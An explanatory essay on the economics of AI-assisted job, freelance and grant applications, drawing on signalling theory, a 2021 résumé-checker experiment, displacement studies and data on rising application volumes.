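# Who Gains and Who Loses When AI Helps Write Job, Freelance and Grant Applications

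## What a written application tells its reader

Employers usually ask for a résumé and often a cover letter, clients on freelance marketplaces for a short proposal and a price, and research funders for a plan of work that can run to many pages. The reader then picks a few applicants out of many. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, applicants have been able to get fluent text on request for little or no money. Whether this helps them, and who loses if it does, depends on what readers were learning from the text before.

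Employers, clients and funders ask for written applications because they cannot see in advance the work they will pay for. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence compared hiring to buying a lottery ticket, because an employer does not know how productive a person will be. The employer may not find out for some time after hiring, since the job takes time to learn, and the contract may rule out new terms in the meantime. A client who hires a stranger abroad to build a website has the same problem, as does a funder who pays for research that nobody has done yet.

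Interviews and trial tasks would reveal more, but they take up the reader's time for every applicant. On Freelancer.com, a large marketplace for short remote jobs, the average job drew about 51 bids in the 2023 data that *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) analyses. Few clients will interview that many people about a small website, but they can skim the proposals.

Readers often have little evidence about an applicant beyond the written application. A Freelancer.com client sees each worker's price, proposal, ratings, reviews, completion rate and country. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs posted there before ChatGPT's release. Using a model of the market to infer ability from workers' effort and prices, they estimated that visible characteristics, such as reputation on the platform, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability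 between workers. About 71% of the workers in the sample had never won a job on the platform when they applied, although these newcomers sent only an eighth of the applications. Clients had to judge them mostly by their proposals.

### Kinds of writing help

Writing tools differ in how much of the work they do. A grammar corrector fixes spelling and phrasing, but the applicant still has to read the advertisement, decide what to mention and write a draft.

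With a general chatbot such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 for $20 a month, a freelancer could paste in a job description and ask for a matching letter. In April 2023, Freelancer.com launched the AI Bid Writer, which needs only one click to combine the job post with information about the worker and return a letter ready to send. It came at no extra charge with memberships from $8.95 a month, and Cui and colleagues judge its letters about as good as GPT-4's. Workers sent most of the tool's letters with little or no editing, and employers could not see which letters came from it.

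Agents also find the vacancies and submit the forms. In October 2024 a reporter for 404 Media's *'I Applied to 2,843 Roles'* used a bot that searched LinkedIn, generated résumés, wrote cover letters and sent 17 applications in an hour. By July 2026 such tools cost about $20, Daniel Chait, chief executive of the recruitment-software company Greenhouse, told Royle (2026) in *CEO of the top-rated hiring platform says the job market is so bad*. He added that employers can no longer tell a serious candidate from one who has auto-applied to a thousand jobs overnight. The average job on Greenhouse's platform was drawing around 254 applicants. Axios (2026) reported roughly 291 applications per hire, up from about 100 in early 2021. Software explains only part of that rise, because people also apply more widely when jobs are scarce.

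A corrector makes it easier to write correctly, and a generator makes it easier to tailor the text to one particular job or call. An agent reduces the effort of applying at all. That matters because an application used to show, at the least, that somebody had thought the vacancy worth the time it took to apply.

### Spence's signalling model

Spence separated attributes that applicants cannot change, such as race or sex, from those they can change at a cost in money, time or mental strain, such as education. A changeable attribute can signal hidden ability only if acquiring it costs able applicants less than it costs others. If it costs everyone the same, applicants facing the same rewards all make the same choice, and the reader learns nothing. In *When trusted signals collapse*, the psychologist Tom Stafford takes a version of this rule from evolutionary biology, writing that a reliable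 signal has to cost fakers more than it costs the honest.

In Spence's example, an employer cannot tell apart two kinds of worker, one worth 1 to the employer and the other worth 2. Each unit of education costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker one half. The employer believes that workers with at least *y\** units are worth 2 and all others are worth 1, and pays them those amounts. Nobody gains by stopping partway or going past *y\**, so each worker chooses either none or exactly *y\**. Less productive workers choose none if 1 > 2 − *y\**, and more productive workers choose *y\** if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1. Both conditions hold whenever *y\** is between 1 and 2.

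The employer then hires people, watches them work and finds the belief correct, so the pattern repeats with the next group of applicants. Economists call this self-confirming state an equilibrium. Education in this example teaches nothing useful for the job and only sorts people. A threshold of 1.9 sorts them no better than a threshold of 1.1, but it requires productive workers to get much more education.

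A cover letter can work the same way. Someone who knows the trade can quickly see what a job needs and say so, while someone who doesn't must look things up or bluff. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) applies this reasoning to business pitches as well as job applications. In the paper's model, the employer or investor wants expertise, and neither the effort behind a pitch nor any polish AI adds has value to them in itself.

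The Freelancer.com data from before ChatGPT fit the theory fairly well. Galdin and Silbert scored how closely each proposal engaged with its job post. On jobs with a budget of $30 to $250, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of winning as much as a $26 price cut. Workers who spent longer on an application tended to score higher and were more likely to complete the job. Surprisingly, the average worker spent only about a minute and a half between opening the post and applying, and the median worker about 42 seconds. But a job drew about 29 applicants and paid the winner $113 on average, so a single application was worth at most about $4 in expected pay. With so little to gain, having to spend even a minute on each application may deter workers who bid on everything.

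### A worked example

Suppose that half of all applicants are able, and that an applicant gains $12 by convincing the reader of their ability. A tailored letter costs an able applicant $5 of effort and a less able one $20. Able applicants write one and net $7. Less able applicants would lose $8 by writing one, so they send no letter and net $0. The reader can therefore trust that anyone who sends a tailored letter is able.

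Now AI cuts the cost to $1 for everyone. Anyone would spend $1 to get $12, so both kinds of applicant write, and the letter no longer separates them. Readers may keep trusting letters for a while, and during that time every applicant nets $11. But the readers are paying for ability that half the applicants lack, as they find out after hiring. If they then ignore letters and treat all applicants alike, each applicant gets the average, $6, and has no reason to write. Compared with before AI, each able applicant has lost $1 and each less able applicant has gained $6.

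| Situation | Able applicant nets | Less able applicant nets | Effort per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, only the able write | $7 | $0 | $5 |
| AI arrives, readers still trust letters | $11 | $11 | $2 |
| Readers ignore letters, nobody writes | $6 | $6 | $0 |
| Readers mark down anyone without a letter | $5 | $5 | $2 |

The last row shows a situation that Spence also described. If readers treat a missing letter as proof of low ability, everyone pays the $1 to avoid suspicion, and readers still learn nothing from the letters. No applicant can safely be the only one to stop writing them. Spence concluded that there can be "stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information". This can happen even when the letter costs every applicant the same.

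The able lose in this example partly because too few of the other applicants are able. If three quarters of applicants were able, the average would be $9, and the able would do better without letters than they did with them. They would break even at a share of seven twelfths, or about 58%. Similarly, in Spence's example, when productive workers make up at least half the population, even they are worse off using education to prove themselves than if nobody could signal.

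In the example so far, the collapse of the letter saves the able applicant $5 of effort, while readers pay out $12 per pair of applicants before and after. But the example leaves out the value of putting the right person in the job. Spence raised the same objection to the education model and called it "well founded". Suppose each pair competes for one place worth $12. A reader who cannot tell them apart picks the less able applicant half the time. If that mistake wastes $30 through bad work, the expected loss is $15, three times the effort saved. The saving is worth having only where a wrong choice costs less than $10. That could well be true for a simple data-entry task, but it is much harder to believe of a surgeon or a five-year research grant.

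### Costly signals, cheap talk and plain information

Applicants also engage in what economists call cheap talk, meaning talk that does not directly affect anyone's payoff, and readers sometimes have good reason to believe it. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine a company, Rayco, that is about to give Sally either a demanding job or an undemanding one. If she would be bored in the undemanding job when her ability is high, and overwhelmed in the demanding job when it is low, she has no reason to lie about her ability, so Rayco can simply ask her. In their example, Rayco's average payoff is 2 if it acts on her answer and 1.5 if it always offers the undemanding job.

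This breaks down if the demanding job pays better and performance is hard to monitor. Sally then claims high ability whether or not she has it, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim, and only a costly signal could inform it. In intermediate cases, Sally would like to exaggerate a little, but not so much that she lands in a job she cannot handle. Rayco may then still be able to trust a rough claim, though a precise one would be worthless.

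In most competitive applications, nearly every applicant wants the reader to think well of them, so "I am passionate about this role" was cheap talk long before ChatGPT. A paragraph showing that the writer had understood the client's problem told the reader more, because it took knowledge and attention to produce. Once software can write that paragraph in seconds, it becomes cheap talk too, which is the change Galdin and Silbert's title refers to.

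A licence number, a link to a finished website or the name of a former employer is useful because the reader can check it, even if it took no effort to write down. AI drafting does not destroy this kind of evidence, and good writing may make an applicant's true record easier to see. This is called the clarity view, while the signalling view is that good writing helps because it is itself evidence of ability or effort. A letter usually contains both facts and signals, so it can lose much of its value as a signal and still be worth reading for the facts.

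### Four separate questions

Who gains from AI-written applications depends on four questions: who gets chosen, what they are paid, how much effort the process takes, and how well the people chosen suit the work. The answers can conflict. In the worked example, the less able do better and applicants save effort, but the results leave out the quality of the matches until someone puts a price on mistakes. Saving applicants time can also create extra work for the recruiters who read their applications.

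Much of the evidence covers only part of this. An experiment that counts callbacks, an employer's first contacts with applicants, can show who gets noticed but not whether the employer was happy with the choice six months later. Galdin and Silbert come closer to covering all of it by simulating the Freelancer.com coding market with written signals removed and writing taking no time or effort. In the simulation, average wages fell by 5%. Workers as a group were 4% worse off, even after counting the writing they no longer had to do. Employers gained less than 1%, because the lower wages roughly made up for the weaker workers they hired.

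## Help that makes an applicant's record clearer

One large experiment suggests that writing software can help applicants find work without leaving employers worse off. In June and July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, an online freelance marketplace offered a grammar and style checker to half the people signing up. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton reported in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (2025) that people with the tool were 8% more likely to find work in their first month, and that employers seemed about as satisfied with them as with other new workers. They took this as support for the clarity view, that better writing helped employers see what applicants could already do.

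### The experiment

People who join the marketplace write a profile, which serves as their résumé when they apply for jobs. Between June 8 and July 14, 2021, 480,948 people started registering, and a random half of them got a form with the checker built in. The checker underlined possible mistakes and showed corrections when the writer hovered over them. It also suggested changes to word choice, tone and style, such as replacing "Rooms that are tiny" with "Tiny rooms". It could not write new paragraphs or respond to a prompt.

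More than half of these people never finished registering. The main analysis covers the 194,700 whom the marketplace approved and who had written something in their profile. Dropping people after random assignment can bias a comparison if the tool affects who drops out, but nearly equal shares of the two groups finished and won approval. An October 2023 revision of the paper, which gives detailed tables, also compares everyone who had started registering, and hiring was again about 8% higher with the tool.

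Wiles and Horton consulted for the marketplace and, according to the published version, received funding from it. None of the authors took money from the company that made the checker. A marketplace would benefit from evidence that a cheap feature gets newcomers hired and keeps clients happy, so the finding about clients deserves a close look.

### Hiring, pay and errors

Within 28 days, 3.09% of new members without the tool found work, compared with about 3.34% of those with it, a relative increase of 8% (95% confidence interval 3% to 13%). In the assisted group of roughly 97,500 people, that is about 240 more people in work, some of whom may have taken jobs from other applicants.

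The assisted group did not search harder or ask for higher pay. People in both groups sent fewer than two applications on average and asked for about $24 an hour, so the extra hires came from employers' decisions.

Average pay was also higher on the assisted group's contracts, at $19.01 an hour against $17.25 on the others', a difference of 10% (p = 0.05). Wiles and colleagues think this is because employers with assisted applicants hired more people who had asked for higher pay. They base this on the fact that new workers on this marketplace rarely haggle, and that the tool changed neither what workers asked for nor how often their pay differed from it.

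The tool had a surprisingly small effect on the writing itself. Profiles in the assisted group had about 5% fewer errors for their length, or nearly 7% fewer according to the paper's appendix. For an average profile of about 70 words, that is roughly one fewer error in every three profiles. Among people who had joined just before the experiment, each additional error was associated with a 1.4% lower chance of finding work. On that basis, the reduction in errors should have raised hiring by about half a percent.

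The mismatch has a few possible explanations. The researchers could not see which suggestions people accepted, so they counted errors with a different program, LanguageTool, which can miss a sentence that is correct but hard to follow. Assisted profiles had more of what LanguageTool labels style errors, and before the experiment, people whose profiles had more of these found work more often. The published version reports that assisted profiles were easier to read. The true effect on hiring may also be closer to 3% than to 8%.

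### Weak writers and non-native speakers

People who made many errors improved their writing most, since good writers had little to correct. Applicants from outside the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia made about twice as many errors as applicants from those four countries, and their error rate fell much further. But their hiring rate did not rise much more than the other group's in relative terms, and it rose less in absolute terms.

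| | From the four English-speaking countries | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per 100 words without the tool | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| Change with the tool | −0.06 | −0.62 |
| Found work in first month without the tool | 5.1% | 2.6% |
| Change with the tool, in percentage points | +0.38 | +0.22 |
| Relative increase in hiring | 7.35% | 8.4% |

For every thousand native speakers offered the tool, about four more found work, compared with about two more per thousand non-native speakers. That difference could easily be chance, but the results give no evidence that the tool narrowed the hiring gap between the two groups.

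The table also makes it harder to attribute the gains to corrected mistakes. Wiles and colleagues describe the fall in errors among applicants from the four countries as significant, but they estimate it at 0.06 errors per 100 words, which is close to zero. Employers still hired about 7% more of these applicants. Either the tool improved their profiles in ways that LanguageTool does not count, or the estimates for the separate groups are too noisy to be very informative.

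### Why employer satisfaction is the test

We would expect more hiring under either view of good writing. If the signalling view is right, the tool gives clean prose to people who could not have written it alone, and employers, unaware of this, hire some of them by mistake. This matches the stage in the earlier worked example when everyone can send a good letter and readers still trust letters. We would then expect the employers to be disappointed once the work starts.

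If the clarity view is right, employers understand the applicants better, and the extra workers they hire should be at least as good as the rest. The two views differ on what should happen after hiring, and the marketplace recorded that too.

When a contract ends, employers there rate the worker out of ten, and the worker never sees the rating. The average was 8.63 without the tool and 8.56 with it, a difference well within chance. In the January 2023 first draft by van Inwegen (who later published as Wiles), Munyikwa and Horton, the averages were 8.835 and 8.84. Public star ratings and the tone of written reviews did not differ detectably either. The assisted group worked no fewer hours, and employers rehired 7.6% of the workers hired from it, compared with 7.9% of those hired from the other group.

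According to the paper, equal ratings are more impressive given the higher pay, because a client who pays 10% more for the same work has more reason to complain.

### How small a loss could the ratings detect?

Most of the people whom employers hired from the assisted group would have found work anyway. If the tool only added 8 hires to every 100, then just 8 in 108, or about 7%, of the group's hires depended on it. Any disappointment with those workers gets averaged in with the ratings of everybody else. Wiles and colleagues write this as

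average rating with the tool = (*r* + 0.08*m*) / 1.08

where *r* is the average rating of the workers whom employers would have hired anyway and *m* is the average rating of the extra ones. Putting the October 2023 ratings into this formula gives an *m* of about 7.6, a full point below the control group. That could be chance, because the margin of error runs from roughly 5.4 to 9.8 even if one treats the 8% as exact. But it means that the data are compatible with extra hires who were noticeably worse, as well as with extra hires who were better.

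The paper reports a similar calculation, based on repeatedly resampling the data, and concludes that it would be "quite surprising" if the extra hires were a full standard deviation (2.4 points) worse. The calculation does not rule out that they were half a standard deviation worse, which would still be a bad surprise for a client. The discussion also describes the assisted group's ratings as slightly higher, as they were in the January draft, but in the revised table they are slightly lower.

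The January draft went further, claiming an 80% chance of detecting extra hires who were 0.2 standard deviations worse, or about half a point. This looks much too optimistic, because a half-point shortfall among 7% of hires lowers the group's average by less than 0.04 points, while the standard error on the difference is 0.08. The October revision applies the 0.2 figure to the average of all hires instead. For the extra hires alone to lower the average by that much, their ratings would have to be more than six points lower on a ten-point scale.

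Rehiring is an even weaker test. If employers had rehired none of the extra workers, the group's rehiring rate would have fallen by about 0.6 percentage points, less than the standard error of 0.7. Hours have a different problem. The average covers everyone in the group, including people who never found work, so 8% more hires should raise it even if employers cut some disappointing contracts short.

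There are two reasons to give the experiment more weight. First, ratings on the marketplace are high but still vary. Among workers with English profiles, those in the United States averaged 9.08 and those elsewhere 8.46. Second, the tool may have changed more than 8% of the hires, by helping some applicants and exposing the weaknesses of others. The pay data are weak evidence of this. If the extra hires were the only change, they would have had to earn about $41 an hour to raise the average from $17.25 to $19.01. That seems unlikely for newcomers, so either the tool also changed who won other jobs or the pay gap is partly due to chance. If the tool changed many hires, the ratings are a better test than the formula implies.

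Averaged over all the assisted workers they hired, employers' ratings therefore probably fell by no more than about a quarter of a point. The experiment provides much weaker evidence about whether the extra 240 or so workers were as good as the rest, and the choice between signalling and clarity depends on how good those workers were.

### The authors' model of clarity

Wiles and colleagues also built a small model to show that better writing can raise hiring and pay without disappointing anyone. In their model, unlike Spence's, how hard it is for workers to produce the signal, a good résumé, is unrelated to how productive they are. Excellent programmers, for example, vary widely in how easily they can describe their work.

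A good résumé still reveals ability, because only able workers have anything impressive to describe. Employers can recognize an able worker who puts effort into a résumé. Less able workers never make that effort, because their résumés would look no different from ones written carelessly.

Let *H* be what an able worker produces and *L* what a less able worker produces, and let *g* be the share of workers who are able. Employers pay each worker what they expect that worker to produce. Anyone with a clear résumé gets *H*. Everyone else gets an average that depends on how many able workers are hidden among them. If a fraction *F* of able workers write clearly, the share of able workers among the rest is

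*p* = *g*(1 − *F*) / (1 − *gF*)

and their pay is *L* + (*H* − *L*)*p*. An able worker makes the effort if the increase in pay, (*H* − *L*)(1 − *p*), is more than the effort costs. In equilibrium, the able worker who is just undecided has a cost exactly equal to that increase.

When a tool makes it easier to write clearly, more of the able workers do so. Fewer of them then have unclear résumés, so *p* falls, and so does the pay of anyone with an unclear résumé. This gives the remaining able workers even more reason to write clearly.

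For example, suppose 40 of 100 workers are able and produce $200 each, while the other 60 produce $100 each. Writing clearly costs half of the able workers $50 and the other half $110. At first, only the able workers with the $50 cost write clearly. The remaining 80 workers include 20 able ones, so employers pay each of the 80 their average output, $125. An able worker with the $110 cost doesn't write clearly, because doing so would bring $200 in pay but leave only $90 after the cost. Then a tool cuts the $110 cost to $50, and all 40 able workers write clearly.

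| Workers | Net pay before the tool | Net pay with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 20 able, already wrote clearly | $150 | $150 |
| 20 able, used to find it too hard | $125 | $150 |
| 60 less able | $125 | $100 |

Employers pay what workers are worth on average in both cases, so they have no reason to be disappointed. Able people who used to present themselves badly gain, and less able people lose because employers no longer mistake them for those abler applicants. This is the reverse of the first section's example, in which AI helped the less able at the expense of the able.

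Workers as a group are $1,000 worse off in this example, because total pay is the same and 20 more of them now spend $50 each on their résumés. If the tool had cut the cost to $20 for all 40 able workers, the group would have been $200 better off. The authors also find that cheaper writing can raise or lower the total. This total, like the one in Spence's basic model, leaves out any value from putting the right person in the right job.

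The model fits the marketplace only loosely. In its basic form everyone has a job, so to explain more hiring it needs the added assumption that workers turn down offers below some personal minimum. Able workers then accept more often, because clear résumés bring them better offers. On the real marketplace, workers named their price first, and nearly all of the newcomers failed to find work in their first month. The model shows that the clarity view can explain the results, but the explanation depends mainly on the disputed assumption that a less able worker cannot produce an impressive résumé.

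### Were employers simply wrong about good writing?

Employers may have been judging applicants' ability by their writing even when the two were unrelated. Suppose a client wrongly believes that anyone who misspells "experience" is a careless web developer. If developers use a spelling checker, more of them get hired, and the client is just as happy with these extra hires as with the others. The result looks the same as under the clarity view, although nobody has learned anything new about the applicants.

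Wiles and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and reply that the clarity view explains the results without assuming that employers make mistakes. That is a reason to take the clarity view seriously, but it does not rule out the alternative, because employers do make mistakes, especially about strangers from other countries whose work they have never seen.

If the tool worked because employers had been wrongly put off by errors, it should have helped able and less able applicants alike, but if it worked by making true records clearer, it should have helped mostly the able. Testing this would require a measure of ability for all applicants, including those who never found work and so have no ratings. The closest evidence in the data is the higher pay among assisted hires, which suggests that employers picked out more skilled people, provided that skilled people ask for higher pay. This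 evidence is modest, with a p-value of 0.05.

Munyikwa's doctoral thesis, *Essays on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence and Future of Knowledge Work* (2024), uses a related approach to estimate how much of the effect of writing assistance on hiring is due to changes such as greater formality and fewer errors. This kind of analysis can identify which changes in the text employers responded to, but it cannot easily establish whether they responded because they understood the applicant better or because they thought better of anyone who wrote that way.

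The paper's conclusion became more cautious over time. The 2023 versions said that good writing in the paper's model "does not signal ability". The abstract of the published version calls it "an imperfect signal of ability" and says that clearer writing helps employers judge applicants. The paper also leaves open the possibility that good writing is a stronger signal in jobs where people write for a living. About 17% of the sample listed writing as their main line of work, but employers had rated only 672 of them, too few to tell.

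### From correcting text to generating it

A grammar checker can only edit what an applicant has already written. It may tidy a sentence in which someone says they have never built a website, but it will not supply a convincing account of how they would build one, as a chatbot will. The model's assumption that a less able worker cannot produce an impressive résumé is therefore reasonable for the 2021 tool but much less so for a text generator. Wiles and colleagues themselves expected writing tools to "ruin" whatever value writing had as a signal of ability.

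Two of the authors, Wiles and Horton, later tested generated text with employers. In *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (2025), they randomly offered employers on an online labour market a first draft of their job post written by a language model. They reported early results in March 2024, so the model was much weaker than those of late 2026. Employers who were offered a draft spent 44% less time writing and were 19% more likely to post a job, but they did not hire more people. Many of the additional posts came from employers who were not very serious about hiring, and the posts were more generic and less informative. Workers wasted time applying to them. Wiles and Horton estimate that the loss per post was six times what employers saved in time.

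In the thesis *Artificial Intelligence in Labor Market Matching* (2024), Wiles attributes the generic posts to employers putting less effort into describing the skills they needed. The same could happen when applicants let a chatbot describe their skills, but this is only an analogy, because job posts differ from résumés. A vague job post mostly makes the match between worker and job worse, whereas an inflated résumé may win the applicant a job at somebody else's expense.

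The tool in the 2021 experiment checked only the profile that applicants reused for every job, not the separate cover letter they had to submit each time. Employers could therefore still judge from the letter how closely an applicant had read the job post, which helps explain why these results were more favourable than later ones from Freelancer.com.

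## Private gains and displaced rivals

The 2021 résumé experiment could not show whether the extra people hired took jobs that would have stayed empty or jobs that would otherwise have gone to other applicants. Economists call the second outcome displacement. If displacement is large, a tool can help everyone who uses it and still leave applicants as a group with no more jobs than before.

### One hundred applicants for ten places

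Suppose that 100 equally able applicants compete for 10 places, and that an assisted application is 1.5 times as likely to win as an unassisted one. If nobody uses the tool, everyone has a 10% chance. If a share *a* of the applicants use it, an unassisted applicant's chance is

10% / (1 + 0.5*a*)

and an assisted applicant's chance is 1.5 times that.

| Share assisted | Assisted applicant's chance | Unassisted applicant's chance | Places won by assisted applicants |
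|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 10% | 0 |
| 10% | 14.3% | 9.5% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 12% | 8% | 6 |
| 90% | 10.3% | 6.9% | 9.3 |
| 100% | 10% | – | 10 |

An experiment that compares assisted with unassisted applicants finds the same 50% advantage whether 10%, 50% or 90% of people use the tool. Early on, when few people use it, that advantage comes mostly from users' gains, but later, when most people do, it comes mostly from non-users' losses. At 10% use, users are 4.3 percentage points better off than before the tool existed, and non-users are 0.5 points worse off. At 90%, users are 0.3 points better off and non-users are 3.1 points worse off.

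Each person still has a financial reason to buy the tool. Suppose a place is worth $1,000 and the tool costs $20. The first buyer's chance rises from 10% to 14.9%, a gain worth $49. The last person without the tool can raise their chance from 6.7% to 10%, a gain worth $33. Everyone therefore buys it, and together they spend $2,000 but end up with the same 10% chance they each started with.

### When applicants can all gain

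The number of places filled is not always fixed. Some employers advertise a job and then hire nobody because no applicant looks good enough on paper. If clearer applications lead them to fill a job that would have stayed empty, the person hired gains without displacing a rival.

Better matches can help people even if the number of hires stays the same. If one firm needs a bookkeeper and another needs a designer, vague letters could lead each to hire the wrong one of two applicants. With clearer letters, the applicants would swap jobs, and all four parties would probably be happier. The example of the 100 applicants leaves this out because everyone in it is equally able.

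Applicants also gain if they get the same results with less work. If 100 people each save two hours, they save 200 hours in total, at least until they start using that time to send more applications.

A research funder with $10 million to award in $1 million grants will make ten awards however well people write. If one team wins a grant through better drafting, another team doesn't get it. AI drafting can therefore benefit researchers as a group only by saving them time. It can benefit science only through that saved time or by helping reviewers pick better projects.

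### How to measure displacement

To detect displacement, researchers need some markets where nobody gets help. In the example, an unassisted applicant has an 8% chance when half of applicants use the tool, which is recognizable as a loss only when compared with the 10% chance in a market without it.

The best-known experiment of this kind tested job-search help in France, well before AI writing tools. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012; published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2013) studied graduates under 30 who had been out of stable work for at least six months. Private agencies offered them help finding vacancies and a personal caseworker they were supposed to meet every week.

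The researchers sorted 235 local job markets into groups of five similar ones. Within each group, they randomly assigned one market to each of five levels of help, with agencies offering it to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible jobseekers. They then randomly chose which jobseekers in each market would get the offer. This let them compare people who got no offer in markets where others did with similar people in markets where nobody did.

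Among people who were out of work at the start, those offered the programme were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job after eight months than those in the same markets who were not offered it. Researchers running an ordinary experiment would have reported that difference as the benefit. But those not offered the programme were 2.1 points less likely to have such a job than their counterparts in markets without it. Compared with having no programme, an offer therefore raised the chance of a long-term job by only about 0.4 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

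Only 35% of the people with an offer took it up, and those who did gained more. Crépon and colleagues estimate that for every 1,000 participants, the programme led 36 to find long-term jobs and caused 48 of the 2,300 or so other eligible jobseekers in the same regions to miss out on one. They warn against taking the net loss of 12 seriously, since zero is well within the margin of error. If they had ignored displacement, they would have credited the programme with 57 jobs. By twelve months, the participants' advantage had gone. The programme seems mainly to have led some people to find work a little sooner and others a little later.

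The paper's model shows why a simple comparison doesn't capture this. Let *θ* be the number of vacancies divided by the total search effort of all jobseekers. A jobseeker without help finds work at a rate *f*(*θ*), and one whose search is *e* times as productive finds it at *e* × *f*(*θ*). The ratio of their rates is always *e*, whatever the value of *θ*. But the help also adds to total search effort, so if vacancies don't keep up, *θ* falls, which lowers everyone's chances. If employers create enough jobs to keep *θ* constant, nobody loses. If the number of jobs is fixed, the result is what the paper calls a "pure rat race", as with the 100 applicants.

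The model also predicts more displacement when jobs are scarce, because better searching by applicants then gives employers little reason to hire more people. In areas with high unemployment, after the 2008 recession began, graduates who were not offered the programme were 7.7 percentage points less likely to find long-term work than graduates in similar markets without it. Elsewhere the researchers found no significant displacement. This suggests that writing tools will harm unassisted applicants most in a weak job market.

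The French results are far from conclusive. The 2.1-point loss is significant only at the 10% level. It was concentrated among men, which the researchers had not expected and could not really explain. They also could not show that the loss grew with the share of people offered help, as the theory predicts it should. This may be because eligible graduates made up only about 19% of young jobseekers, so offering help to 75% of them instead of 25% raised the share of all young jobseekers offered help only from about 5% to 14%.

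Earlier research was mixed too. Crépon and colleagues cite a Danish study that found signs of substantial displacement, a British study that found no significant effect, and an experiment on an online marketplace in which giving some workers short jobs seemed to take little from others. A freelance marketplace could test whether AI help for some applicants hurts the rest by offering a writing tool to different shares of applicants in different job categories and comparing how unassisted applicants fare across categories.

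### Twice as many applications for the same jobs

The example holds the number of applications fixed, but AI also makes it easier to send more of them. In the Freelancer.com coding market, Galdin and Silbert counted an average of 28.9 applications per job before ChatGPT's release and 62.7 afterwards, up to July 2024. The share of jobs that employers filled fell slightly, to 97% of its earlier level, while an application's chance of winning fell to 45% of its earlier level. That drop is about what you would expect if the same number of jobs were divided among more than twice as many applications.

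Each job received about 4 applications from newcomers before and 13 after. Applications from workers who had already won a job on the platform rose from about 25 to 50 per job, so these workers sent most of the extra applications.

On this market, applicants as a group seem to have spent more time on extra applications than they saved on each one. The average time spent on an application fell from 1.47 minutes to 1.08 by the spring of 2024, but the number of applications per job doubled. If the applications with recorded times are typical, the total time workers spent competing for one job rose from about 43 minutes to 68. The winner still earned only about $110.

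Application counts from the wider job market vary widely. The human-resources software company Workday (2026) released its latest Global Workforce Report on October 5. *69 Applicants per Filled Role (and the AI Application Flood)* (Past the Bots, 2026), a blog post by a company that sells résumé checks, gives the report's median for jobs that employers filled. HR Dive (2026) gives an average for all jobs from Employ, a recruitment-software firm. The applications-per-hire figure mentioned earlier comes from the recruiting firm Ashby, as cited in *The job application got faster. The job search got worse* (Walker, 2026).

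iCIMS, which also sells hiring software, reports much lower figures, and these have recently fallen. The figures appear in a November report (iCIMS, 2025) and, for April 2026, in BioSpectrum Jobs' *AI Is Reshaping Early Career Hiring Expectations, New ICIMS Data Reveals*.

| What the figure counts | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancer.com coding jobs, average per post | 29 (2021–22) | 63 (Dec 2022–Jul 2024) | Galdin and Silbert |
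| Workday, median per filled job | 58 (2025) | 69 (2026) | Past the Bots |
| Employ, average per job | 207 (2024) | 258 (2025) | HR Dive |
| Ashby, applications per hire | about 100 (early 2021) | about 291 (reported Aug 2026) | Walker |
| iCIMS, average per opening | 33 (Oct 2025) | 31 (Apr 2026) | iCIMS; BioSpectrum Jobs |

A few very popular jobs can pull an average far above the median, and a count per hire goes up whenever employers advertise jobs and don't fill them. Each firm also has data only on its own customers. The trend within a row is therefore more informative than the differences between rows. LinkedIn has a figure for applicants rather than jobs. Its chief executive, Dan Shapero, says jobseekers are sending 30% more applications than before the pandemic (Burleigh, 2026, *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*).

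### How much of the rise is due to AI?

Applications per hire can rise a lot without any new technology. Suppose 1,000 jobseekers send ten applications each and employers hire 100 of them, a ratio of 100 applications per hire. If a downturn raises the number of jobseekers to 1,200 and cuts hires to 80, the ratio rises to 150, even though each person still sends ten applications. If each person also sends 30% more, it rises to 195.

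Something like this downturn has been happening. BambooHR's *More Applicants, Fewer Hires* (2026) reports that applicant numbers on the HR-software firm's systems have surged since 2021, while completed hires have fallen every year since 2022. Employers have also been filling more jobs internally. *Resourcing and talent planning report 2026* (Hogarth and McCartney, 2026) describes a slowdown in British recruitment amid rising employment costs, new legislation, economic uncertainty and advances in AI. AI could be raising the ratio of applicants to hires by increasing applications and perhaps also by reducing hiring.

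The iCIMS data are a good reason not to blame writing tools for everything. In April 2026, job openings on its systems were 15% above their March 2025 level, but application volume had dropped 10%, even though applicants had better AI tools than a year earlier. Past the Bots reports that 84% of jobseekers in Workday's data used AI in their search, but this figure doesn't measure how many extra applications they sent, since somebody who asks a chatbot for interview tips may count as a user.

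The Freelancer.com data are stronger evidence because demand there hardly changed. Galdin and Silbert's sample has about 1,440 jobs a month before ChatGPT and 1,390 after, so weaker demand cannot explain much of the fall in applicants' chances.

It is unclear why workers sent so many more applications. The platform's AI tool wrote 14% of the later ones, or about 9 per job. Even if workers would have sent none of these without the tool, it would account for only about a quarter of the 34 extra applications per job. ChatGPT probably led to some of the rest, but Galdin and Silbert could not see what workers wrote outside the platform. The number of different people applying also rose by 46%, and some of the additional applicants may have started freelancing for reasons unrelated to AI. Based on these numbers, I think AI caused a substantial part of the increase on Freelancer.com and an unknown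 part elsewhere.

### Who pays for the extra applications

With 63 applicants for a job that pays $108, one application is worth at most about $1.70 to its sender. Nearly all of that gain comes from lowering the other applicants' chances, since the client was probably going to hire someone anyway. The client also has another 110 words to read. Unless a platform caps applications or charges for them, the sender has no reason to consider either effect.

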